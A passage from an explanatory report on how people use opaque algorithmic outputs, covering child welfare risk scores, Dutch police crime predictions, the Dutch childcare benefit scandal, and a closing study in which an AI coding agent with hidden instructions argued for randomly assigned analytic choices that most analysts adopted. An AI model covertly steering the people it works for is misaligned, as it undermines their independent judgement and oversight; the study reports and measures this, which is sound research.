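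The proposal would change who can explain a diagnosis. When the AI alone clears a scan, no radiologist has weighed its result, so there is no judgement opacity, but nobody can give a reason based on the image either. A patient whose cancer the AI missed would have to ask how the model works and why the hospital sent her scan to the AI. The hospital could answer the second question if it recorded its rule for dividing cases. When a radiologist reads a scan alone, the model's opacity no longer matters to the diagnosis, but the rule for dividing cases still does.

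If a hospital divided its cases, the lung radiologists would also lose the tool's help in those they handled alone. They valued it because it occasionally found a nodule they had overlooked. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to test the arrangements in pilot programmes and publish the results. According to RSNA, they also suggest that independent bodies certify AI systems for clinical use, because regulators do not normally examine how a tool fits into daily work.

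The choice between these remedies depends largely on whether radiologists can learn to combine an AI's results with their own. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the AI alone would rank a randomly chosen abnormal case above a normal one 85 per cent of the time, and that the best combination of AI and radiologist would do so 88 per cent of the time. Their participants did not achieve this gain, even after studying 50 examples of the AI's output. Longer experience may not be enough either, since Urbanside's lung and breast departments had both used their tools for several years but learned opposite habits.

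## Child welfare screeners and family risk scores

After Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score in 2016, a software fault showed its child welfare staff some wrong scores for a time. Researchers could later calculate what those scores should have been. This allowed them to study how people respond to unexplained results that the researchers know are wrong, which Lebovitz and colleagues could not do.

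The county, which includes Pittsburgh, receives reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. State law requires it to investigate every report of abuse, but it can dismiss other reports, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), about 82 per cent of reports fell into this discretionary group after the county introduced the score. Call screeners recommend which of these discretionary reports to investigate, and a supervisor reviews each recommendation.

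### What the score predicts and what screeners see

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years. It uses earlier child protection reports, birth records, and records of contact with the courts, the jail and other county services (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). The records cover the children, their parents, other household members and the alleged perpetrators, but the tool does not use race as an input.

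Each child receives a score from 1 to 20, but the screener sees only the highest score in the household. The original version used two models, one predicting whether the child would be removed from home and the other whether someone would report the child again. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an example with two children. The older child scored 12 for removal and 15 for another report, while the younger scored 7 and 11. The screener saw only the 15 and could not tell which child or which prediction it referred to. The county later dropped the model that predicted another report, partly because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

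For some families, the screener no longer sees a number at all. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes three displays:

| Household | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Investigate |
| Score of 1 to 12, with all children aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Do not investigate |
| Any other household with a score | The score | None |

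A supervisor must approve a decision not to investigate a high-risk family, but a decision to investigate a low-risk family needs no approval. The county has changed the exact cut-offs over the years. The investigators who visit families never see the score, so it cannot directly influence what they conclude.

The county still appears to use the tool. Its undated web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it in the present tense. The page presents the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", but the model predicts removal, which is not quite the same. A child can suffer harm that no court hears about, and a removal depends partly on what investigators and judges decide. In December 2025 the department's director, Erin Dalton, defended the tool in StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk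 models?*, which reported that only a handful of American agencies had adopted such models. The federal Administration for Children and Families encouraged more agencies to adopt them in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026).

### Decisions made with wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines 11,802 referrals in which screeners saw a risk score and could choose how to respond. A fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have little or none. Most displayed scores were still equal or close to the correct ones.

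At that time, a removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" label, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the referral. The county investigated 66 per cent of all referrals with this label, but only 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake. Since the 66 per cent includes the mistaken labels, the gap in investigation rates between correctly and mistakenly labelled referrals must be somewhat larger than nine points.

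Screeners seemed to cope better with scores that were too low than with scores that were too high. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county investigated almost 60 per cent when the correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent otherwise. For families who should have had the mandatory label, the investigation rate was about the same even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. When scores were too high, investigation rates were clearly lower only in the highest range.

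Investigators provided a partial check on these decisions. Among investigated families in the same 11 to 15 range, they opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others, so the screeners' extra investigations do not seem to have been wasted. But nobody investigated the families whom screeners dismissed, so this check does not measure how many they wrongly turned away.

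It is less certain that screeners noticed the errors. They had the caller's account and could open the original records, which were still correct. A screener who read about several earlier investigations might have decided to send someone to the house without asking why the score was only 12. That decision would protect the children just as well, but it would be an independent judgement that happened to agree with the correct score.

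The 57 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. Some of these families would have received a visit without the label, because the county investigated around 45 per cent of discretionary referrals overall. Others may have deserved a visit for reasons that the model did not consider. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the corrected score as the model's proper estimate, but that estimate could still be wrong about a family. They recalculated the score later, when the records sometimes named a different person as the perpetrator, although they think this made little difference.

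Before the county adopted the tool, it investigated 58 per cent of the families who would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards it investigated 71 per cent. If the rate was about the same whatever score screeners saw, the score can explain only part of this increase. Perhaps screeners paid more attention to family history once they knew that the county had a tool based on it. However, few families had very wrong scores, so the investigation rates for those families are less certain.

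### Two comparisons of racial disparities

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared workers' decisions with those the score alone would have produced. They found that the score alone would have led to a larger gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children than the workers' decisions did. They also interviewed workers about how they used the score.

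*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022), a summary by one of the researchers, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. A prison term ten years ago, the worker said, "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If Black parents were more likely to have old criminal records, ignoring those records would narrow the racial gap even if the worker never thought about race. GroupLens therefore credits workers with reducing the disparity whether or not they intended to.

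Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They instead compared decisions made before and after the county introduced it, using 79,725 discretionary referrals. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The tool reduced this gap by an estimated 3.3 points. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who looked at a shorter period, found no significant change in racial disparities.

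The two findings are compatible. Workers had a gap of 11 points without the tool and about 8 with it. If the score alone would have produced a gap of 15 points (an invented figure), then workers and the tool together produced a smaller gap than either would have alone. The comparison with the score alone depends on how researchers turn scores into decisions, since someone must choose a cut-off before a score of 14 means "investigate".

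Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest effect among high-risk families, whom the county investigates by default, so the default may have mattered as much as the prediction. Grimon and Mills's *Better Together* (2025) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county that gave workers a score without such a default. The trial found a smaller racial gap among low-risk children. But only 4 per cent of the children in the Colorado county's system were Black, so the result may not hold in Allegheny County, where about half of referrals involve a Black child.

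The county could narrow the gap by overlooking children in danger, so a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that both unnecessary investigations and missed cases became less common for Black and white children. But they identified these errors by whether children were later removed from their homes. Officials and courts decide on removals, and any bias in their decisions would also bias the measure of errors.

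### How screeners guessed at the model

The screeners knew little about the model whose scores they were correcting. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed them at work and interviewed them. According to a summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which has little reason to exaggerate the problem, screeners did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. One asked a researcher to explain the system. Others reran the tool with slightly different data to see whether the score changed.

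This is a sensible experiment, but the display makes the result hard to interpret. In the county's example with two children, a screener who corrected a fact about only the younger child might see a score of 15 both before and after, because the older child's score determined the result. She could wrongly conclude that the fact did not matter. A change that affected the older child would also be invisible if it was too small to move the score by a full point. The department acknowledges that some of the workers' theories about the tool were inaccurate.

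The screeners had received training and the county had published a detailed methodology, so much of what they did not know was available. The opacity was therefore partly organisational. The screeners also felt that managers discounted their feedback about the tool. The department plans a training module on how the tool works and individual feedback about overrides.

When deciding whether to rely on the score, screeners used the details of the allegation to build an account of what was happening in the family. They also considered what they thought the tool did well or badly, and whether its prediction was relevant to their decision. The tool predicted removal within two years, which is different from whether a child is safe today. Some screeners felt pressure to follow the score, or did not want the extra work of disagreeing with it.

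### Recorded discussions in Douglas County

Researchers usually learn about such reasons from interviews after the decision. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses what caseworkers said while they were deciding. Douglas County, Colorado, had just introduced a similar tool and randomly assigned teams to meet with or without access to the score. The county recorded the meetings on video, and the researchers transcribed 41 of them, covering 207 referrals.

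A team first reviewed the family's history, then read the new report and discussed what to do. This took about ten minutes on average. Teams with access to the score opened it only after reaching an initial view, and were supposed to consider it before making a final decision. The tool used 460 pieces of information to predict whether a child would be placed outside the home within two years. It did not use information from the new report or the parents' criminal records.

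Caseworkers welcomed a very high or low score when it matched their view, and moved on. They found middle scores unhelpful, with one calling a 12 "a very neutral number" and another calling the middle scores "useless". The screen also showed what share of children with each score later entered care, but nobody discussed these figures, which would have put the scores in perspective. Even at a score of 20, only 35 per cent of children entered care, and below 9, less than 5 per cent did.

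When the score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually explained why they disagreed with it. They thought the tool relied too much on a family's past, gave too much weight to particular risks such as alcohol, and lacked context. One team dismissed a report about a child despite a score of 19. A caseworker argued that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school.

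Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had dismissed an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation.

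The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions (a coefficient of −0.02 per point, with a standard error of 0.04). They took this as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind, but it is weak evidence. The estimate is so imprecise that a ten-point increase in the score could have multiplied the odds of an investigation by anything from about 0.4 to 1.8. And if the scores and the caseworkers' decisions reflected the same risks, they should have been associated even if caseworkers never looked at the scores. The lack of a clear association may instead mean that the scores reflected family history while caseworkers responded mainly to the new allegation.

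Scores may have more influence elsewhere. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. When supervisors received a risk score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, and reports of further maltreatment fell. The families in this trial were already under investigation, and the supervisors were making different decisions from screeners.

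### What the transcripts add to the decision records

A database would record the dismissed report with a score of 19 as an override, much like a bail judge's departure from a recommendation, but would leave out the soap and the walk home from school. Caseworkers in the transcripts also justified four dismissals by pointing out that the family already had a social worker or counsellor. They may have agreed that the family was in trouble but thought a new investigation would add nothing. To an outsider, these dismissals might look like disagreements about risk.

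The transcripts are just as useful when people agree with the score. Because the teams formed a view first, they were usually not deferring to the score when they dismissed a case with a low one. In Allegheny County, a screener could have dismissed such a case after seeing the score and looking no further.

Caseworkers also misunderstood the tool. They expected high scores for parents with long criminal records, although the tool did not use criminal records. In one case involving several such records, a caseworker guessed that the score would have been 1 without them. That explanation was wrong, but the team's reason for investigating did not depend on it: the child had been hurt in a fight with their mother.

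The caseworkers' criticisms of a score cannot explain a view that the team formed before seeing it. They could explain why the team did not change its mind afterwards, but the evidence suggests that they were at least partly rationalisations. Caseworkers criticised the tool's reliance on history when a score contradicted them, but Eiermann and colleagues never saw them criticise a score that agreed with them. Yet a low score for a family with no history has the same weakness whether the team wants to dismiss the report or investigate it.

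A rationalisation can still be a good argument. The tool ignored the new report, as the training had explained, so a team with fresh evidence of an injury had good reason to discount a low score. The caseworkers' comments before they opened the score are better evidence of why they decided as they did. But people can be wrong about their own reasons, and some caseworkers may have withheld theirs in front of colleagues. The camera may also have affected them. A stronger test would give different teams the same written case with different scores. If teams complained about missing context only when the score contradicted them, that complaint would probably not be the reason for their decisions.

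### Correcting for errors without finding the fault

The Allegheny County case is fairly good evidence that people can resist a model's errors without understanding the model, provided they have another source of information. The screeners had both the call and the original records. The success is narrow, though, because the fault corrupted the tool's copy of the data and left the originals intact. If an earlier report had named the wrong parent, the score and the screener's own reading could both have been wrong in the same direction.

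Even when screeners resisted individual errors, they did not discover the fault. They saw only a score, not the values used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have noticed the problem if the screen had shown that the tool was counting no earlier investigations for a family that had several. But they also suggest that showing the values might have discouraged screeners from opening the original records, making them more likely to miss families with falsely low scores.

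The screeners had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions without the tool. The senior workers were far more likely to investigate at the same score, so the difference may partly reflect their greater caution. Child welfare offices have high staff turnover, and no one has tested whether screeners who have always had a score would do as well with a faulty one.

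## Dutch police and tax officials who received outputs without reasons

The screeners in Allegheny County could open a family's original records when a score looked wrong, which partly made up for how little they knew about the model. Two Dutch agencies arranged the work differently. The police put intermediaries between a crime prediction model and the managers who deployed patrols. The tax administration had officials check childcare benefit applications that a model rated as risky, but did not show them the reasons for the rating.

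### A map of likely crimes

In 2012, the Dutch police began work on the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which predicted where and when burglaries, car thefts and other common crimes would occur. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva studied its use from October 2016 to April 2019 for *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022). Waardenburg spent 565 hours observing intelligence officers, mainly in a department of about 15 people at one police station in a large city, and conducted 33 interviews with intelligence officers, police managers, data scientists and patrol officers. She did some of the department's work and helped new colleagues learn to use CAS, so she heard discussions that the managers did not. She could observe only one department this closely, though intelligence officers from other stations described similar problems at regional and national meetings.

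CAS divided the country into small squares. For each square it used 47 variables, such as the average house price and the time since the last burglary, and three years of crime records. Its method was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₄₇*x*₄₇

Here *p* is the probability of a certain crime in that square within two weeks. Squares with *p* above a threshold appeared in colour on a map, darker for higher probabilities. The map did not show which variables had raised the probability.

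Police managers did not want to use the map themselves. One told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." The data scientists worked in another building and met the intelligence officers about twice a year. During a trial in five cities in 2015, evaluators from the police academy noticed that intelligence officers were generating the predictions for managers. Until then, these officers had mostly done low-status work in a back office, searching databases for colleagues. The evaluators recommended that the officers also update the predictions with local news, such as a burglar's arrest, and explain why a crime was likely.

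The data scientists agreed that the predictions needed this local knowledge, but did not think intelligence officers had to understand the model. "They just get the maps," one said. The intelligence officers therefore had to explain predictions without knowing what had produced them.

### How intelligence officers replaced the predictions

At first the intelligence officers passed every prediction on to the managers. To prepare a weekly overview, they selected a time slot from a menu 168 times and typed each prediction into a document. They were afraid to leave out one that might come true, and assumed that the managers knew what the predictions were based on. The managers found the lists too long and tended to ignore them.

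The intelligence officers then tried to find out why a square had turned red. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show them, but received only a list of the variables. So they looked for their own explanations in the police databases, and asked patrol officers about locks, street lighting and residents in the areas on the map. They cut the weekly overview from about 28 time slots to five and from about 56 locations to two. They also added details such as "mainly student houses" and the names of possible suspects.

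Some of this work probably improved the advice. The intelligence officers wondered why CAS so often predicted burglaries in the morning, and found a likely answer in the burglary reports. If a family left home at eight and returned at six to find a broken window, the report gave the whole ten hours as the time of the burglary. CAS apparently counted the burglary at eight, so burglaries of such homes at various times of day would all be counted in the morning. The intelligence officers suggested another method, but the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method".

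Other changes are harder to defend. The intelligence officers removed burglary predictions for places with no burglary in the previous week, although these were the places where managers could have learned something new from a prediction. The developers had left data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling, but the intelligence officers added suspects' names and photographs.

Managers liked the shorter advice and gave the intelligence officers about 20 minutes at the start of regular management meetings. Around this time, the station won a national award for the country's largest fall in burglaries, 47 per cent in a year. The managers largely credited the algorithm. Waardenburg and colleagues point out that criminals may have moved on to other crimes, such as cybercrime. The station with the largest fall is also likely to have had some luck.

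Eventually the intelligence officers stopped relying on CAS. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool, with no learning algorithm, that stored police reports and showed past patterns. They used this tool and their own judgement to identify problems, and sometimes checked afterwards whether the CAS predictions matched. Nobody compared the accuracy of their advice with that of CAS, so it is unknown whether patrols benefited from the change.

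### Patrols that followed a colleague's judgement

The managers did not know about the change. The intelligence officers now presented one slide of advice with no source, and the head of their department said, "We should keep these choices away from police management." The officers had some reason to think that managers would not mind, because managers looked at their phones instead of the handouts during presentations and usually followed the advice anyway.

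Managers continued to talk as if CAS were guiding them. One said that it helped "to give direction to police work". In an email, managers explained that they were sending a specialised team to an area for two weeks because of the burglary predictions. Patrol officers had to report at the end of a shift that they had visited the places on the list. They could reasonably believe that an algorithm had chosen a neighbourhood when a colleague had chosen it using a spreadsheet. The intelligence officers could create this impression just by leaving out the source of their advice.

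The managers' behaviour resembles automation bias, except that the advice came from people. The managers might have asked more questions if they had known this. An auditor who tested CAS for errors or bias at that point would have learned little about why patrols went where they did. The data scientists would have known no more, since they believed that the intelligence officers were making CAS predictions meaningful to the police.

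The police decided after an evaluation to phase out the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) from 1 December 2025, according to its entry in the official Algorithm Register. A notice from the justice minister (Van Weel, 2026) includes an MP's question about whether CAS had ever had clear goals, measurable criteria for success or formal quality standards. The question does not establish that it lacked them, but if nobody had defined success, that would help explain how one station could replace the predictions without its managers noticing.

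### Whether the map could have come with reasons

Waardenburg and colleagues conclude that the gap between the model and the intelligence officers could not be bridged, because machine learning is opaque by nature. They think even the data scientists could not follow the predictions in practice, given the amount of data and the number of predictions. This describes how the officers experienced CAS, but is less convincing as a description of the model. They call CAS a relatively simple algorithm, and logistic regression makes it fairly easy to calculate how much each variable contributes to a prediction.

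In an invented example, CAS gives an average square a 1 per cent chance of a burglary. In one neighbourhood, two recent burglaries add 1.4 to the sum in the formula, the short time since the last one adds 0.4 and high house prices add 0.2. The total of 2.0 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which raises the probability to about 7 per cent. An intelligence officer who saw these three numbers would know that recent burglaries accounted for most of the increase.

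The intelligence officers had asked for almost exactly this. One said that even a "top three" of the variables would help. Another explained that if a prediction came from past burglaries, he could recommend more patrols, but if it came from the area's wealth, the police should advise residents to improve their locks.

Such a list would have had limits. A model can divide weight arbitrarily between overlapping variables, such as the number of recent burglaries and the time since the last one, and a variable that predicts burglary need not cause it. The apartment price experiment also showed that people can see a model's weights and still miss its mistakes. But the intelligence officers wanted to know what to investigate, and the list would have given them a place to start. Most of the opacity seems organisational, because the people who could have calculated the reasons worked in another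 building and did not think anyone needed them.

### A risk score for childcare benefit

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance and checks many of the details later, so parents may have to return money they have already spent. In 2013 it introduced a risk classification model to choose which applications officials should check before payment. The administration's benefits director said the aim was to catch errors early and so spare parents large repayments.

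The most detailed account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The resulting scorecard assigned points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare provider. Each application received a total score between 0 and 1. Each month, officials checked the 100 applications with the highest scores, although the benefits department also said that they checked, in principle, everything above 0.8.

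One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model treated people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. Lacking Dutch nationality raised the score but could not make it high without other indicators. The department dropped this indicator in October 2018, when training showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

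Nationality is somewhat relevant to childcare benefit, because foreign applicants must be living in the Netherlands lawfully. But the indicator ignored residence status. A French mother registered with a Dutch municipality met the residence condition, yet the model raised her score as it did for a foreigner with no right to live in the country. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the department could have used a more precise indicator, and that this one was unlawful and discriminated by nationality.

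The authority did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International calls the practice racial profiling, arguing that it treated people differently by ethnicity. The two disagree mainly about when a distinction by nationality also counts as one by ethnicity. They agree that the model made officials more likely to check a foreign parent than a Dutch parent whose application was otherwise the same.

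### What officials and parents could find out

Officials who checked an application could not see which indicators had raised its score. The tax administration confirmed in writing that the employee "does not know why the system selects a case". Officials could see the applicant's nationality in the file, but not that it had added to the score.

The lack of reasons made the check harder to do well. An official who knew that an application had scored highly because the applicant lived far from the childcare provider could have started by checking the two addresses. One who saw that foreign nationality had contributed to the score could have complained or discounted the score, as caseworkers in Colorado did with scores based on old family history. Instead, officials knew only that the application had come up for checking, and had to look for anything that might be wrong.

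The model was a black box to the officials largely because the tax administration did not show its indicators and their points on their screens. The data protection authority obtained eight scorecards from 2016 to 2019, and each listed both. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two possible values for nationality differed by nine points. An employee with a scorecard and an application could have worked out much of the reason for a high score. Amnesty International also calls the model a black box, but emphasises that it could learn by itself.

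Parents knew even less. Amnesty International reports that the tax administration stopped their benefits and asked for more evidence. When parents asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, they often received no answer. A parent who had forgotten to sign a childcare contract could send in payslips and invoices without learning that the missing signature was the problem. An official could have explained this by checking the file, without knowing anything about the model.

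The tax administration also misinformed the data protection authority. In July 2017 it said that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select applications for extra checks. In April 2019 the benefits director admitted that this was not entirely correct. The authority could not confirm the tax administration's claim that the nationality indicator dated back to 2013, because nobody had documented the model's training before March 2016. An employee had also deleted the results of searches by nationality, citing privacy rules.

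### Harm from the model and harm from the rules

The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the national scandal that followed led to the fall of the government in January 2021. Amnesty International's press release *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes these accusations to the algorithm, but the organisation's full report calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal.

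Parents also came under suspicion in ways that did not involve the model. If officials checked 100 high-scoring applications a month, they would have checked 7,200 in the six years from 2013 to 2018, and some of those would have contained real errors. That is too few to account for tens of thousands of false accusations, although officials may have checked more, because the department also described a threshold of 0.8.

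A separate team investigated organised fraud, often by looking into all the parents who used a particular childcare agency. Tips came from the police, municipal health services and other parts of the tax administration. The tax administration said the model did not select these cases, although the team sometimes looked up risk scores for more information.

Employees searched by nationality without using the model. In early 2014 they retrieved the details of every Ghanaian who had applied for childcare benefit since the start of 2013, and of every Bulgarian who had applied in the second half of that year. In their summary of the Ghanaian search, they noted that they had found no link between nationality and abuse. Removing the nationality indicator from the model would not have prevented these searches.

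The harshest consequences came from the repayment rules and how officials applied them. Parents could lose their benefit over a missing signature or for paying their share of the costs late, and then had to repay large sums at once. Some fell into debt or lost their homes, and some marriages broke down. Amnesty International adds that the tax administration had to recover enough money to fund its own fraud detection, which gave it a reason to demand repayment whether or not the accusation was correct.

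Other investigators also concentrated on enforcement. According to the data protection authority, the National Ombudsman found in 2017 that the benefits department had been disproportionately harsh, and an advisory committee later found that it had deliberately exceeded the limits of enforcement. A parliamentary committee published the report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and Amnesty International relied on it for much of its account of the harm.

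An invented example shows the effect of each of these causes separately. Two mothers, one Dutch and one foreign, have each forgotten to sign a childcare contract. The Dutch mother has a 1 per cent chance of being checked and the foreign mother a 2 per cent chance, because the model uses nationality as an indicator. Any official who finds the missing signature demands €10,000. The foreign mother's expected loss is therefore €200, and the Dutch mother's is €100. Without the nationality indicator, each would have an expected loss of €100. If officials instead let people sign late, neither mother would lose anything, even with the biased model.

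The causes were partly connected, however. If officials marked an application as incorrect because of a missing signature, the model would learn to flag similar parents, so strict enforcement would affect who came under suspicion next. The published evidence does not show how often this happened.

Redress also dealt mainly with the false accusations. In January 2021 the government announced fixed compensation for each victim. Amnesty International objected that this took no account of individual circumstances and offered nothing specifically for discrimination. If the model had selected a parent partly because of her nationality, she would have had trouble proving it in any case, because neither she nor the official who checked her file had seen the reasons for her score.

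In a December 2021 letter to parliament, the state secretary for finance recalled that the government had accepted the data protection authority's conclusions (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the use of nationality data. The fine punished the discrimination but did not compensate the parents.

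### Hidden judgement and withheld reasons

Both models used readable points or weights, but in both agencies the people who acted on the output did not see them. If the tax administration had published its scorecard in 2017, parents and journalists would have learned that foreign nationality raised the score. Once the police intelligence officers had stopped relying on CAS, publishing all its weights would have explained its predictions to residents in detail, but those predictions no longer determined where the station sent its patrols.

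In Bordt and von Luxburg's notation, tax officials received the model's recommendation, *f*(*x*), without its reasons. Police managers received the model's output through intelligence officers, whose advice was *h*(*f*(*x*), *w*), where *w* stands for police reports and conversations with patrol officers. By the end, *h* depended almost entirely on *w*, but the managers still thought they were acting on *f*(*x*).

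The police could have made this visible by requiring an author and a source on every piece of advice. A slide might have shown that an intelligence officer recommended patrolling an area because of three burglary reports, and that CAS had predicted nothing unusual there. Managers could then have asked about the reports, and the data scientists would have discovered that the station had largely abandoned their system. The police could also have compared the officers' advice with CAS's predictions, and might have found that the officers were right to trust their own advice.

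The tax administration would have needed to show officials the points behind each score and tell parents which document was missing. The risk that fraudsters could exploit a published scorecard is a reason to keep some indicators from the public, but not from the officials who check the applications, and it does not justify refusing to tell a parent that she forgot to sign a contract. Even complete openness would have left the repayment rules in place, so a parent who knew exactly why she owed the money might still have lost her home.

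## Analysts who adopted an AI agent's randomly assigned preferences

In an experiment published in October 2026, professional data analysts seem to have mistaken an AI's preferences for their own judgement. This is nearly the opposite of the mistake made by the Dutch police managers, who thought an algorithm was guiding their patrols when it was actually a colleague. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts work with an AI agent, a program that writes and runs code as well as answering questions. A coin flip decided what the agent would recommend.

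The agent was Claude Code, made by Anthropic, which also ran the study. The company's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), describes a common assumption that in such work the agent writes the code, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. These decisions often have no correct answer, so the usual ways of measuring reliance on AI do not apply to them.

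### Two ways to measure a farm's productivity

The analysts' client was a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. About 40 per cent of members had enrolled, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The board wanted to know whether to offer the service to every farm or discontinue it. It required productivity to rise by about 3 to 4 per cent, but had not defined productivity.

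Analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could recommend anything. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Changes over time on enrolled and other farms | Levels on enrolled and other farms, with statistical adjustment |
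| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to their production |

An invented farm illustrates the first choice. Before it enrolled, the farm harvested 5 tonnes per hectare at an operating cost of $1,000. The advisers recommended more fertiliser, and the farm now harvests 5.3 tonnes at $1,050. Its yield per hectare has risen by 6 per cent, well above the board's threshold, but its yield per dollar by only about 1 per cent. The first measure makes sense if the cooperative wants more grain to sell, and the second if its members worry about their profits, but no one can tell from the data which of these matters more.

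### How a coin flip identifies the agent's influence

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The researchers call this the agent's lean. The agent had hidden instructions to bring up the choice and make the best honest case for its option. It could not invent data or conceal unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know any of this. A fifth coin flip set whether the agent favoured rolling out the service or discontinuing it.

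In the flight simulator and maze studies, researchers measured over-reliance by counting how often people accepted wrong advice. They could not do that here because both options were defensible. Counting how often analysts agreed with an ordinary agent would not have been enough either, since an analyst and the agent might have preferred the same option for the same good reason. With random assignment, analysts whose agent favoured yield per hectare should, on average, be otherwise the same as those whose agent favoured yield per unit of cost, so a difference between their choices must come from the agent's assigned preference or from chance.

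Suppose 90 per cent of the first group choose yield per hectare, compared with 18 per cent of the second. The effect of the lean is then 90 − 18 = 72 percentage points. The other 82 per cent of the second group choose the agent's option, so if the groups are equally large, (90 + 82) / 2 = 86 per cent of all analysts follow the lean.

These invented percentages produce the trial's actual averages. Across the four analytical choices, analysts followed the agent's lean 86 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance. The effect of the lean was 72 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 83. If nobody rejected an option merely because the agent favoured it, analysts would have chosen differently in about 72 of every 100 decisions had the agent been assigned the opposite lean. In the other 28, they would have made the same choice either way, and half of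 those choices happened to match the lean. The 86 per cent figure therefore somewhat overstates the agent's influence, though 72 is still very high.

### From four small choices to a recommendation

Analysts followed the agent's preference most often on how to measure productivity (92 per cent) and least often on which farms to cover (81 per cent). The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was weaker. When it favoured a rollout, 54 per cent of analysts recommended one, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured discontinuing the service. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate this effect at 17 percentage points, but it is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069), and a trial of this size cannot rule out either a sizeable effect or no effect.

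The analysts had less room for judgement by then, because they could compare their estimate with the board's threshold. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices, each of which could move it by several percentage points. Some analysts recommended a compromise, such as a one-year trial. Among those who recommended either a rollout or discontinuation, the leans on the four analytical choices correctly predicted 82 per cent of recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

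This prediction is stronger evidence of a cause than the branch office in the earlier housing example, because the researchers assigned the agent's preferences at random. It is less certain than the results on individual choices, because the researchers had not planned it in advance and it concerns at most 50 recommendations. Still, it suggests that a supervisor who reviewed only the last step would have missed most of the agent's influence.

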